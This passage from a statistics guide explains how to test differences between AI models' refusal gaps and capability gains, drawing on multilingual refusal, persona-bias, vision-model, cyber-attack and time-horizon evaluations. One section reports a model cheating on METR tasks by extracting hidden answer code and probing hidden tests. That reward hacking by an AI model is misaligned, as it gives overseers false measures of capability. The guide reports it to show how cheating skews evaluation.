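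Statistical software reports this quantity as an interaction coefficient. In a regression with one row per answer,

refusal = b0 + b1 × A + b2 × G + b3 × (A × G)

The variable A is 1 for answers from model A and 0 for answers from model B, and G is 1 for prompts about the group and 0 for neutral ones. With the invented rates, b0 is 10 points (B's refusal rate on neutral prompts), b1 is 0 (the models' difference on neutral prompts), b2 is 3 (B's gap) and b3 is 2 (how far A's gap exceeds B's). Only a test of b3 shows whether the gaps differ. The coefficient b2 is B's gap alone, not an overall gap, because B is coded as 0.

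If both models answered the same prompts, the rows are not independent. Clustering the SE by prompt, or by matched pair in the third design, gives essentially the same SEs as above. With several models and groups, the regression has one interaction term for each combination of a non-baseline model and a non-baseline group. A joint test of all these terms checks whether the gaps vary between models.

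Many researchers prefer logistic regression for yes-or-no marks. It models the logarithm of the odds of refusal. The group multiplies A's odds of refusing by 1.59 and B's by 1.34. The ratio of these two factors is 1.18, and b3 in this regression is the logarithm of that ratio. With separate prompts for each cell, the p-value for b3 is 0.59, close to the 0.54 for the difference in percentage points. The two versions agree here because all four rates are similar, but they can disagree badly when the rates are far apart.

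### English and Somali

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali. Refusing was the right response to all of them. Each model answered each prompt once at temperature 0, with an English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The SEs in the last column come from the published counts and the paired formula √[(D − d²)/n], where D is the share of requests that a model refused in exactly one of the two languages.

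| | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Only in English | Only in Somali | Gap (points) | SE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 93 | 0 | 93 | 2.6 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 82 | 4 | 78 | 5.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 73 | 2 | 71 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 4.9 |

Dahir used the exact McNemar test to check whether each of the four gaps differed from zero, and the largest p-value was about 2 in a trillion. He ranked the gaps by size but did not test whether they differed from each other.

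Aya's gap exceeds Qwen's by 7 points. If the errors in the two gaps were independent, the SE of this difference would be √(5.0² + 5.0²), or 7.1 points, giving an interval from −7 to 21 and a p of 0.32. The order of these two models is therefore uncertain, even though the evidence that each has a gap is very strong. Llama's gap exceeds Gemma's by 53 points with an SE of 5.5, so Llama's is clearly larger.

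The errors are probably not independent, because all four models answered the same requests and a clumsy translation could confuse several of them at once. Calculating the exact SE of the difference between two models' gaps requires the item-level results, but the published counts limit its size. It can be no larger than the sum of the two models' separate SEs. Even at that maximum, every pair of models except Aya and Qwen would differ significantly, though Llama and Aya only barely (15 points, p = 0.048). For Aya and Qwen, a positive correlation between the models' gaps on individual requests would shrink the SE. The correlation would have to be at least about 0.74 to make their 7-point difference significant, and the counts allow no more than 0.79. It is therefore unresolved which of the two has the larger gap, unless they failed on almost exactly the same requests.

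A gap in refusals is also different from a gap in harmful compliance, because some responses neither refuse nor comply. Dahir's judge, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, labelled each response as refused, complied or unclear, and used "unclear" for answers that were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language.

| | Complied in English | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|
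| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 17 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Llama and Gemma differ by 53 points in their refusal gaps, but switching from English to Somali raised compliance by 12 points in Llama and 10 in Gemma, a difference of 2 points with an SE of about 4. Aya, which has the second-largest refusal gap, complied less often in Somali than in English. When Dahir reread the 30 Somali answers labelled as compliance, he found only nine coherent harmful passages written mainly in Somali. All nine came from Gemma, the model with the smallest refusal gap, probably because it is the most proficient in Somali.

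Dahir later added 50 harmless Somali prompts to check how well the models handled the language. Gemma gave a helpful answer to 32% of them and the other three models to 2% or fewer. Aya refused 34% of these harmless prompts but only 5% of the harmful ones, so its Somali refusals seem to have little to do with harm. Dahir therefore interprets the main result as a mix of explicit refusals failing to carry over into Somali and the models' poor Somali. The comparison between models is also weakened because Aya ran at 16-bit precision and the others were compressed to about 4 bits, and compression may damage Somali more than English.

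### The reference category

A regression with many groups compares each of them with one baseline, and the significance marks in its table refer only to those comparisons. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 open-weight models how a certain kind of person would classify a text, for example whether a Black person would call it offensive. They used 15 such personas, three tasks and nine wordings, and counted false refusals by looking for openings such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A logistic regression then estimated the effect of each persona, with these results among others:

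| Persona | Coefficient | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.62 | yes |
| White | 2.18 | yes |
| Transgender woman | 1.37 | yes |
| Transgender man | 1.31 | yes |
| Woman | 0.01 | no |
| Man | −0.06 | yes |
| Atheist | baseline | |

The atheist persona became the baseline because it was the first category. A coefficient of 2.62 means that the odds of a refusal were e^2.62, or about 14, times as high for a Black persona as for an atheist one. For a White persona they were about 9 times as high. Both coefficients are significant, but neither tests whether the models refused Black personas more than White ones. The estimate for that comparison is 2.62 − 2.18 = 0.44, or odds about 1.55 times as high, and it needs its own SE:

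SE(b_Black − b_White) = √[ SE_Black² + SE_White² − 2 × Cov(b_Black, b_White) ]

The covariance is positive because both coefficients contain the same chance error from the atheist results, which cancels in the subtraction. If each persona's log-odds has an SE of s, each coefficient has an SE of 1.41s. Treating the two coefficients as independent would give their difference an SE of 2s, but the correct value is 1.41s. Published tables rarely include covariances, so readers usually can't calculate the correct SE. The researchers can avoid this calculation by refitting the regression with White as the baseline, so that the coefficient for Black is the difference between the two.

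Most of the interesting comparisons in this table are between groups other than atheists. The coefficient for men is significant and the one for women is not, but they differ by only 0.07, and the table doesn't test that difference. We can also use the coefficients to calculate a difference of differences. Being transgender adds 1.36 to the coefficient for women (1.37 − 0.01) and 1.37 to the one for men (1.31 + 0.06), so the effect is practically the same for both.

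The difference between Black and White personas is probably real for these 16 models. The average refusal rates were 14.67% for Black personas and 12.34% for White personas, with more than 100,000 responses per persona. Treating the responses as independent gives an SE of about 0.15 points for the 2.3-point difference. The responses are not independent, because the same texts recur in many prompts and went to every model, but the difference would still be significant if the SE were seven times as large.

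The effect of a persona on refusal seems to differ between models. In the results of Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, several Llama and Gemma 2 models had high refusal rates for Black and White personas, while Qwen1.5-32B refused most often for non-binary and transgender ones. Their regression can't capture such differences because it has no persona-by-model terms, so it assumes that a persona multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor in every model.

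*Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2026), a study of abortion stigma, uses a better baseline. Five models filled in an established questionnaire on behalf of 627 invented women, and a separate regression for each model used White women as the baseline for race. The coefficient for Black women therefore tests the difference between Black and White women, which is the comparison the researchers wanted. Four of the five models gave Black women significantly higher scores for worry about being judged. This result does not show that the fifth model differs from the other four, which would require a test of the interaction between model and race.

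The same study also compares the models with real patients, and its published figures allow a direct test. Black women scored 0.40 lower than White women among the patients (p < 0.01), while the model OSS-20B scored them 0.22 higher (p < 0.001). These p-values imply SEs of at most 0.155 and 0.067. The two gaps therefore differ by 0.62 with an SE of at most 0.17, which is highly significant if the regression assumptions hold.

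### Harmful requests about 41 groups

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) studied whether models protect some groups better than others. The researchers inserted the name of each of 41 groups, defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality, into each of 800 harmful templates, such as a request for a dialogue that belittles the group. They gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tested Gemini twice, once with its safety filter off and once with the filter set to block only the most probable harms. As in SomaliBench, a refusal was the desired response, so a low refusal rate meant less protection.

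The models generally refused most often when the target was a marginalised group. Averaged over all models, refusal rates were highest for transgender men and transgender women among the genders, Mexicans among the nationalities and Jews among the religions. They were lowest for men and women, for Americans, Canadians and the French, and for Taoists. Among the sexual orientations, every model complied most often with requests about heterosexuals.

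Khorramrouz and Levy used chi-square tests, one for each model setting and attribute, to check whether the mix of refusals, partial refusals and compliance varied between groups. Fifteen of the 16 tests were significant. These tests directly check whether a model treats, say, the ten religions differently, but a significant result does not identify which religions differ. The study reports no tests of whether the gaps differ between models.

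The exception was gender in GPT-4o. Its p-value is 0.087 in the text but 0.209 in the table, and the table's figure matches the test statistic. Khorramrouz and Levy describe this as the only combination without refusal bias and contrast it with earlier findings of gender bias in language models. One non-significant result among significant ones doesn't show that GPT-4o differs from the other models. The sizes of the test statistics are better evidence. With 4,000 answers from each model, the statistic for gender was 10.87 for GPT-4o and 867 for Llama. It would average 8 for a model with no gender differences. A model-by-gender test would almost certainly confirm that these two models differ.

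A non-significant gender difference would not show that GPT-4o is even-handed. GPT-4o refused 644 of the 800 templates for all five genders, so its refusals could vary on only the other 156, and no gender gap in its refusal rate could exceed 19.5 points. Llama refused only 301 templates for every gender, so its gaps could reach 62 points. The chi-square test also assumes that all 4,000 answers are independent, although each template was used for all five genders. This makes the test too conservative, and a test that compared the genders within each template might have found a difference in GPT-4o as well. Khorramrouz and Levy did use such a test, Friedman's, to compare the lengths of the refusals.

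The judging method also complicates comparisons between the models. A keyword filter identified about 72% of responses as refusals, and each model classified its own remaining responses. Agreement with human annotators was very good for full refusals but poor for telling partial refusals from compliance. It is therefore safer to compare gaps between models using full refusals alone.

The filter hardly changed the overall mix of Gemini's responses, but it may have widened the gaps between groups. For all four attributes, the chi-square statistic was about two to two and a half times as large with the filter on as with it off (622 against 293 for gender). Whether the filter widened the gaps went untested, but a filter-by-group interaction term would test it.

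The researchers also tested combined groups, such as "Mexican men", with 400 templates per combination. When one component had a high refusal rate and the other a low one, the combination differed significantly from the low-refusal group but not from the high-refusal group. They concluded that the combined groups have refusal rates similar to those of the high-refusal group, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the rates are similar. At refusal rates around 85%, a test of this size that ignored the shared templates would detect a true 4-point difference less than half the time.

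### Percentage points, ratios and odds

The choice of scale can change which of two models has the larger refusal gap. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) tested six vision-language models, which take images as well as text, by showing them pictures of people from five demographic groups and asking questions such as "Describe this person." Four of the models rarely refused, while Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision refused often. The table compares refusals for Asian and Middle Eastern faces in three of the models.

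| | Refused, Asian | Refused, Middle Eastern | Gap (points) | Ratio of refusal rates | Ratio of answer rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.8% | 37.5% | 13.3 | 1.35 | 0.79 | 1.72 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7% | 49.1% | 15.6 | 1.32 | 0.69 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.8 | 2.00 | 0.99 | 2.02 |

Qwen2-VL's gap is about 17 times as large as GPT-4o-mini's in percentage points, but GPT-4o-mini's is larger as a ratio of refusal rates, because it refused twice as often for Asian faces. Qwen2-VL's gap is again larger if the evaluator uses the ratio of answer rates, because GPT-4o-mini answered almost every time and its ratio is close to 1. The odds ratio ranks the two gaps the same way whether it is calculated from refusals or answers, because switching between them only inverts it.

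The large ratio for GPT-4o-mini is based on only 16 refusals in one group and 8 in the other, out of 1,000 responses each. Even if the responses were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.9 to 4.7. On the same assumption, the two models' gaps differ by 12.5 points with an SE of 2.3 (p < 0.001), but their ratios do not differ significantly (p = 0.37). A claim that GPT-4o-mini is "more biased in relative terms" would therefore have little support.

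Independence is also a generous assumption here. The 1,000 responses for each group came from ten images, ten prompts and ten repetitions, and ten faces are a small sample of any population. With 100 responses per image, an intraclass correlation of just over 0.07 in the models' difference would be enough to make the 12.5 points non-significant as well. Liao and colleagues repeated the audit with real photographs, again ten per group, and report that the gaps within Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision persisted. (Their summary says refusal rates vary "from 0 to 65% across groups", but most of that range lies between models. The largest gap within one model was 15.6 points, and picking out the widest gap after seeing the results tends to exaggerate it.)

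The choice of scale depends on the claim:

- For the number of people affected, percentage points are the natural scale. If equal numbers of people from both groups send such pictures, Qwen2-VL refuses 13 more requests per hundred from one group than from the other. GPT-4o-mini refuses fewer than one more.
- A ratio suits a claim about relative risk, such as "this group gets twice as many false refusals", particularly when refusals are rare in both groups. The evaluator should say whether the ratio is of refusals or of answers.
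- Odds suit a claim about the mechanism, for instance that a group's name shifts the model's threshold for refusing by a fixed amount. The same shift can then produce very different gaps in points. Doubling the odds takes a refusal rate from 50% to 67%, but from 1% to only 2%.

The scales can disagree only when both models' gaps point the same way and the models have different refusal rates in the baseline group. If only one model has a gap, or the gaps point in opposite directions, the models differ on every scale. If the baseline rates are equal and the gaps point the same way, the model whose refusal rate for the other group is further from the baseline has the larger gap on every scale. When the scales disagree, an evaluator could choose the one that gives the more striking result, so it is best to choose the scale beforehand and publish all four refusal rates so that readers can calculate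 the gaps on the other scales.

### Ceilings and floors

Gaps are hardest to compare when a refusal rate is close to 100% or zero. In SomaliBench, Llama and Gemma both refused all 100 English requests, so the 53-point difference between their gaps is the difference between their Somali rates, 60% and 7%. The English results don't show which model refuses more reliably in that language. Dahir's interval for each model's true English rate runs from 96% to 100%, and less blatant requests might have produced different rates.

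Aya refused only 83 of the English requests, so its gap could hardly have reached Llama's 93 points. In percentage points, Llama's refusal rate fell significantly more from English to Somali than Aya's did. But Llama's Somali rate was 7% of its English rate and Aya's was 6%, which is practically the same. The odds ratio doesn't help, because Llama refused all 100 English requests, which makes its odds of refusing in English undefined. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to every count, which gives Llama an odds ratio of about 2,500 between English and Somali. Adding 0.1 gives about 13,000, so the result depends mainly on the arbitrary choice of what to add.

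The same problem occurs at the lower end in the persona study. Qwen2.5-32B never refused, and the regression gave it a coefficient of −19.34 relative to Llama2-13B. This coefficient and that of another Qwen2.5 model are the most extreme in the table, but neither is marked as significant, even though Llama2-13B refused 87% of the prompts in the offensiveness task. With no refusals, the true log-odds could be almost any large negative number, so the coefficient's SE is enormous. A reader who relied on the significance marks would conclude that Qwen2.5-32B doesn't differ detectably from Llama2-13B.

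Two other models in that study show how the baseline affects a gap. Adding a persona to the offensiveness task raised refusals by 12.4 points in Llama2-13B and by 13.2 points in Gemma2-9B. Without a persona, Llama2-13B already refused about 75% of the time, so its rate could rise by at most about 25 points, while Gemma2-9B almost never refused. The odds of refusing rose by a factor of about 2.3 in Llama2-13B and about 500 in Gemma2-9B, though the factor of 500 depends on the very few refusals that Gemma2-9B made without a persona. Prompts that each model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers are the most useful for comparing models on such a task.

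### Why a difference of gaps needs so many items

Suppose an evaluator measures a gap on N items in total and its variance is V. Splitting the items evenly between two subgroups, or between two models, leaves N/2 for each. Half the items means twice the variance, so each half gives a gap with variance 2V. The variance of the difference between the two gaps is

2V + 2V = 4V

and its SE is twice that of the overall gap. Because variance falls in proportion to the number of items, the difference needs four times as many items to be as precise as the overall gap.

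The difference is also often smaller than the overall gap. Detecting an effect half as large with the same power requires halving the SE, which again takes four times as many items, or 16 times as many in total.

In the invented evaluation with 1,600 separate prompts, the overall gap is the average of 5 and 3 points, or 4 points, and its SE of 1.6 (p = 0.01) is half that of the difference between the gaps. For 80% power, a true overall gap of 4 points requires about 2,060 prompts and a true difference of 2 points about 33,000. With separate prompts in four equal cells, the number per cell is

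n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p_A1(1 − p_A1) + p_A0(1 − p_A0) + p_B1(1 − p_B1) + p_B0(1 − p_B0) ] / δ²

where δ is the difference of gaps to be detected. Giving the same prompts to both models helps a great deal. At the rates of disagreement assumed earlier, about 7,000 shared prompts would be enough.

The factor of 16 applies only when the difference is half the size of the overall gap. If one model has a gap and the other has none, the difference is twice the overall gap, and detecting it takes no more items than detecting the overall gap. An uneven split increases the number of items needed. If a fraction q of the items belongs to the smaller subgroup, the variance of the difference is V/[q(1 − q)], which is 4V for an even split but about 11V when the smaller subgroup has 10% of the items.

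Detecting a true difference of 7 points between Aya's and Qwen's English–Somali gaps would take about 800 pairs of requests if the two models' errors were independent. Dahir plans about 500 pairs for the next version of SomaliBench, which could be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 9 points.

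## Comparing capability gains

A gain is a difference between two measurements, so testing whether one gain is larger than another requires a difference of differences, as in a comparison of two refusal gaps. What counts as an independent observation depends on the kind of gain. When an evaluator compares a new version of a model with an old one, or a model before and after training, the independent observations are questions or runs of a task. A claim about the training method, rather than the model it produced, needs several training runs, because two runs of the same method can produce models with different scores. In a trial of AI help, each person is one observation, however many tasks that person attempts.

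### Two checkpoints in a simulated network attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer networks. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model had finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs. No model had finished it before. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10 runs.

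The newer checkpoint finished 6 of 10 runs and the older one finished 3, but the difference is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). The p-value is the probability that randomly dividing the nine successes and 11 failures into two sets of ten would give a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −12 to 60. The newer checkpoint would have needed to finish at least 9 of its 10 runs for a significant result, since 8 gives a p-value of 0.07. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, an evaluator needs roughly 40 runs of each checkpoint for 80% power. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished 3 of 10, so its comparison with the newer checkpoint has the same p-value.

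On AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", the first checkpoint never succeeded and the newer one completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value for that network alone is 0.21. An exact test that compares the checkpoints within each network and then combines the results gives a p-value of about 0.07. This is moderate evidence that the newer checkpoint is better, although the result for each network alone is clearly non-significant.

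Mixing up the two checkpoints can also distort comparisons with other models. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was not notably better than GPT-5.5. The research organisation Epoch AI attributes this view partly to benchmark results from the early checkpoint rather than the much stronger April version.

### Counting steps as well as finished runs

Scoring runs only as finished or unfinished treats a run that stops at step 31 the same as one that stops at step 2, while counting completed steps distinguishes them. The first Mythos checkpoint completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April. The Mythos checkpoint finished 3 runs and Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten, a difference with a p-value of 0.21.

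To test the 6-step lead instead, an evaluator needs the spread between runs. AISI shows only the range from lowest to highest, which tends to widen with more runs and is not a confidence interval. But the published averages imply a minimum spread for Mythos. Three of its ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 17.7. Even if those seven were identical, the standard deviation across the ten runs would be 6.9 steps. If the runs of Opus 4.6 varied by the same amount, the lead would have an SE of 3.1 steps and a p-value of about 0.07. The step counts would then be noticeably stronger evidence than the number of completed runs, from the same 20 runs.

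Each model still has ten observations, not 320, because a run that gets stuck loses all the later steps. The steps also differ in difficulty, so six steps in one part of the attack may be a larger gain than six in another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores progress by those. A model that gets stuck also gets no credit for later steps it could have done. The first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of Cooling Tower, so its failure there is weak evidence about its skill with industrial control systems, which the test was meant to measure.

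The measured gain of a new model over an old one can depend on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the models may process. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run and found that recent models benefit disproportionately from a higher limit. An evaluator who allowed only 10 million might therefore measure a smaller gain.

More runs would make the results for The Last Ones more precise, but every run attacks the same network. A general claim about attacks on company networks would require testing on many different networks, and AISI has two. It therefore does not use them to estimate how fast the length of tasks models can complete is growing. Neither network has active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

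### People with and without AI help

A trial of AI help compares people, who vary far more than runs of one model and cost far more to test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and the leading language models of the time (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

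The main outcome, chosen in advance, was success in all three core tasks. Four people with AI help achieved it (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI help might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that, at the much lower rate observed in the internet-only group, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling.

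As in the network attack, partial progress gives more information. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the group with AI help for 21 of them. They also pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model's assumptions, runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. These results suggest a modest benefit but do not establish one. The team also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the estimate applies to a single task, not the whole workflow.

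In the cell-culture task, AI help raised the success rate by a factor of 1.25 in the full group, which was not significant (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the factor was 1.28, which was significant (p = 0.025). The two estimates are almost identical, so the change in significance is not evidence that AI help works better for people who attend regularly. Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which test only for a benefit, and two-sided p-values would be nearly twice as large. The full group is also the safer comparison, because access to AI may have affected who kept attending.

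In the trial, nonverbal reasoning also had practically the same association with success in cell culture in both groups, with odds ratios of 1.95 in the internet-only group and 1.84 in the group with AI help. The association was significant in the internet-only group (p = 0.020) but not in the AI group (p = 0.075). Hong and colleagues tested the interaction and found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.90), so the two separate p-values are not evidence that AI makes up for weaker reasoning.

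### Comparing two trials on the log scale

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and researchers will want to know whether newer ones help more. Suppose a later trial found that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 2.5, with an interval from 1.4 to 4.5. This interval would exclude 1, unlike the earlier trial's, so journalists might report that AI has begun to help novices in the laboratory.

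The comparison is easiest with logarithms. Doubling a success rate and halving it are then equally far from no effect, and dividing one ratio by another becomes a subtraction. An interval for a ratio is usually lopsided, but it is roughly symmetric after taking logs, so an SE can be recovered from its two ends:

SE(ln R) = (ln upper − ln lower) / 3.92

This gives 0.32 for the trial by Hong and colleagues and 0.30 for the invented one. (Using a credible interval in this way is an approximation.) With 1.4 for the earlier ratio, which is also the middle of its interval on the log scale, the difference is

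ln(2.5) − ln(1.4) ± 1.96 × √(0.32² + 0.30²) = 0.58 ± 0.86

Converted back from the log scale, the later gain is 1.8 times the earlier one, with an interval from about 0.76 to 4.2 and a p-value of about 0.19. The two trials together do not show that the newer models help more. With these standard errors, the factor in the later trial would have had to be about 3.3 for the difference to be statistically significant.

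A larger second trial would not solve the problem, because even if it measured the factor of 2.5 without error, the uncertainty of the first trial would keep p at about 0.07.

A significant ratio would still not show that the models caused the change, because two trials differ in much else:

- Later participants may have more practice with language models. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, and some people with access still hardly used the models.
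- The tasks, the equipment and the thresholds for success may differ, and so may the time allowed.
- The comparison group matters too. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries in search engines, and a later trial that left them on would be measuring a different kind of help.
- The models ran without the safety classifiers that block some dangerous requests. A trial with these filters on could find less benefit from a more capable model.

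The available models also changed during the trial, since participants gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end. A single trial with three randomly assigned groups (internet only, old model, new model) would avoid most of these difficulties. The ratio of the two gains would then be the success rate with the new model divided by the rate with the old one, because the internet-only rate cancels.

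Sometimes the data are good enough to show that two gains differ. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic in 2026. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's overall judgement was less precise, at 1.3 to 3 times. It cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that unusually slow progress in the earlier period may have inflated the ratio.

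### Time horizons

METR is better known for expressing capability as a length of task. The 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced, is the time that skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It is a measure of difficulty and not of how long the model itself works. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

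Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file:

| | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 |

Opus 4.6 has about twice the horizon of GPT-5.2. If the errors were independent, the interval for that ratio would run from about 0.6 to 11. (The interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided even on the log scale, so this calculation uses its two sides separately.)

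The intervals are wide mainly because the estimates depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. METR's post on its modelling assumptions (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and intervals computed with a bootstrap that resamples families, then tasks, then attempts. A strong model's horizon depends on the few longest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which left little to limit its estimate from above.

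The models all attempt the same suite, so part of this error is common to them and cancels in a comparison. The published intervals can't show how much cancels, because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. An analyst could find out by drawing thousands of random selections of tasks and calculating the ratio of the two models' horizons on each one. In a post on the limitations of the measure, METR (2026) says only that error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller". It adds that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

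Opus 4.6's twofold lead is much larger than that, but it also rests on few tasks. About 15% of the suite is public. When METR excluded those tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12.0 hours to 7.2, while the horizons of most other models changed by 5–10%. A handful of machine-learning research tasks accounted for nearly all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. If GPT-5.2's horizon changed as little as those of most models, Opus 4.6's lead on the private tasks would be only about 20%.

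Measuring a capability gain also requires testing both models on the same task suite. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). The models had not changed, but the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the version of GPT-4.

Some errors matter less for gains than for single scores. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that tasks of equal length vary a lot in difficulty, and that ignoring this makes the horizons at 80% success about ten times too long. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor cancels out when an analyst divides one model's horizon by another's.

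### How the scoring of cheating changes a gain

An evaluator must also decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

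| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as successes | more than 270 | not given |

Under the usual scoring rule, which doesn't count cheating as success, GPT-5.6 Sol shows no gain over Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours. If cheating counts as success, its horizon is more than 22 times as long as Opus 4.6's. The interval under the usual rule, 5 to 40 hours, includes neither of the other two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the bootstrap resamples tasks and attempts but applies the same scoring rule every time. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

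No rule for scoring cheating is neutral between models that cheat at different rates. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives a model credit for finding a flaw in the test. Excluding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so changing the wording between two evaluations could create an apparent gain or hide a real one. Evaluators comparing two versions of a model should score both under each rule and publish all the results. If the newer version is ahead under every rule, the treatment of cheating cannot explain its lead.

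### Models with different starting scores

Like refusal gaps, capability gains depend on the scale and the starting score. If training raises model A's score from 60% to 80% and model B's from 90% to 95%, A gains 20 points and B gains 5, but both error rates fall by half.

The strongest models reach a benchmark's ceiling first. In AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks, six would take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results measurable. A better model could not score higher than Mythos Preview on those six tasks.

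Chance can also make low initial scores appear to improve more. An unusually low score is probably due in part to bad luck, so it is likely to rise when measured again. This effect is called regression to the mean. For example, an evaluator might run a model once on every question, train it, and then retest it only on the questions it failed. Suppose the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Even if the training had no effect, the model would pass a third of the failed questions on the second run. It would also fail a third of those it had passed if they were retested, so its overall score would stay at 50%. An evaluator who looked only at the failures would report a gain from 0% to 33%.

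The claim that training helps weaker models most runs into the same trouble. A model with unlucky first runs has both a low starting score and a large apparent gain. If the true gain is the same for every model, a regression of the measured gain on the starting score still has an expected slope of

−(variance due to luck in the starting scores) / (total variance of the starting scores)

If true starting scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and luck has a standard deviation of 3, the slope of gain against measured starting score is −9/25, or −0.36. A model that measures 10 points lower at the start then appears to gain 3.6 points more, on average. To avoid this bias, the evaluator can use one set of runs to decide which models or questions are weak, and separate runs to measure the starting scores.

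Errors in task lengths can have a similar effect. For many of its tasks, METR has only one or two human completion times, or an estimate. METR notes that extreme values in noisy data are likely to be exaggerated, so most of the tasks listed as longest probably take less time than listed. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models but hardly affects those of older ones, so the error does not cancel in a ratio between them. METR's rough correction, which is very uncertain, lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about 25–40%.

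Luck matters most when the true gains are small. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR test, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, so there was little room for improvement. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR checked their gains and found they were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. An agent that tries many changes and keeps the one with the fastest time will often keep a lucky measurement, so evaluators have to time the chosen version again to measure the gain.

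## Comparing rare failures and claiming that safety has not changed

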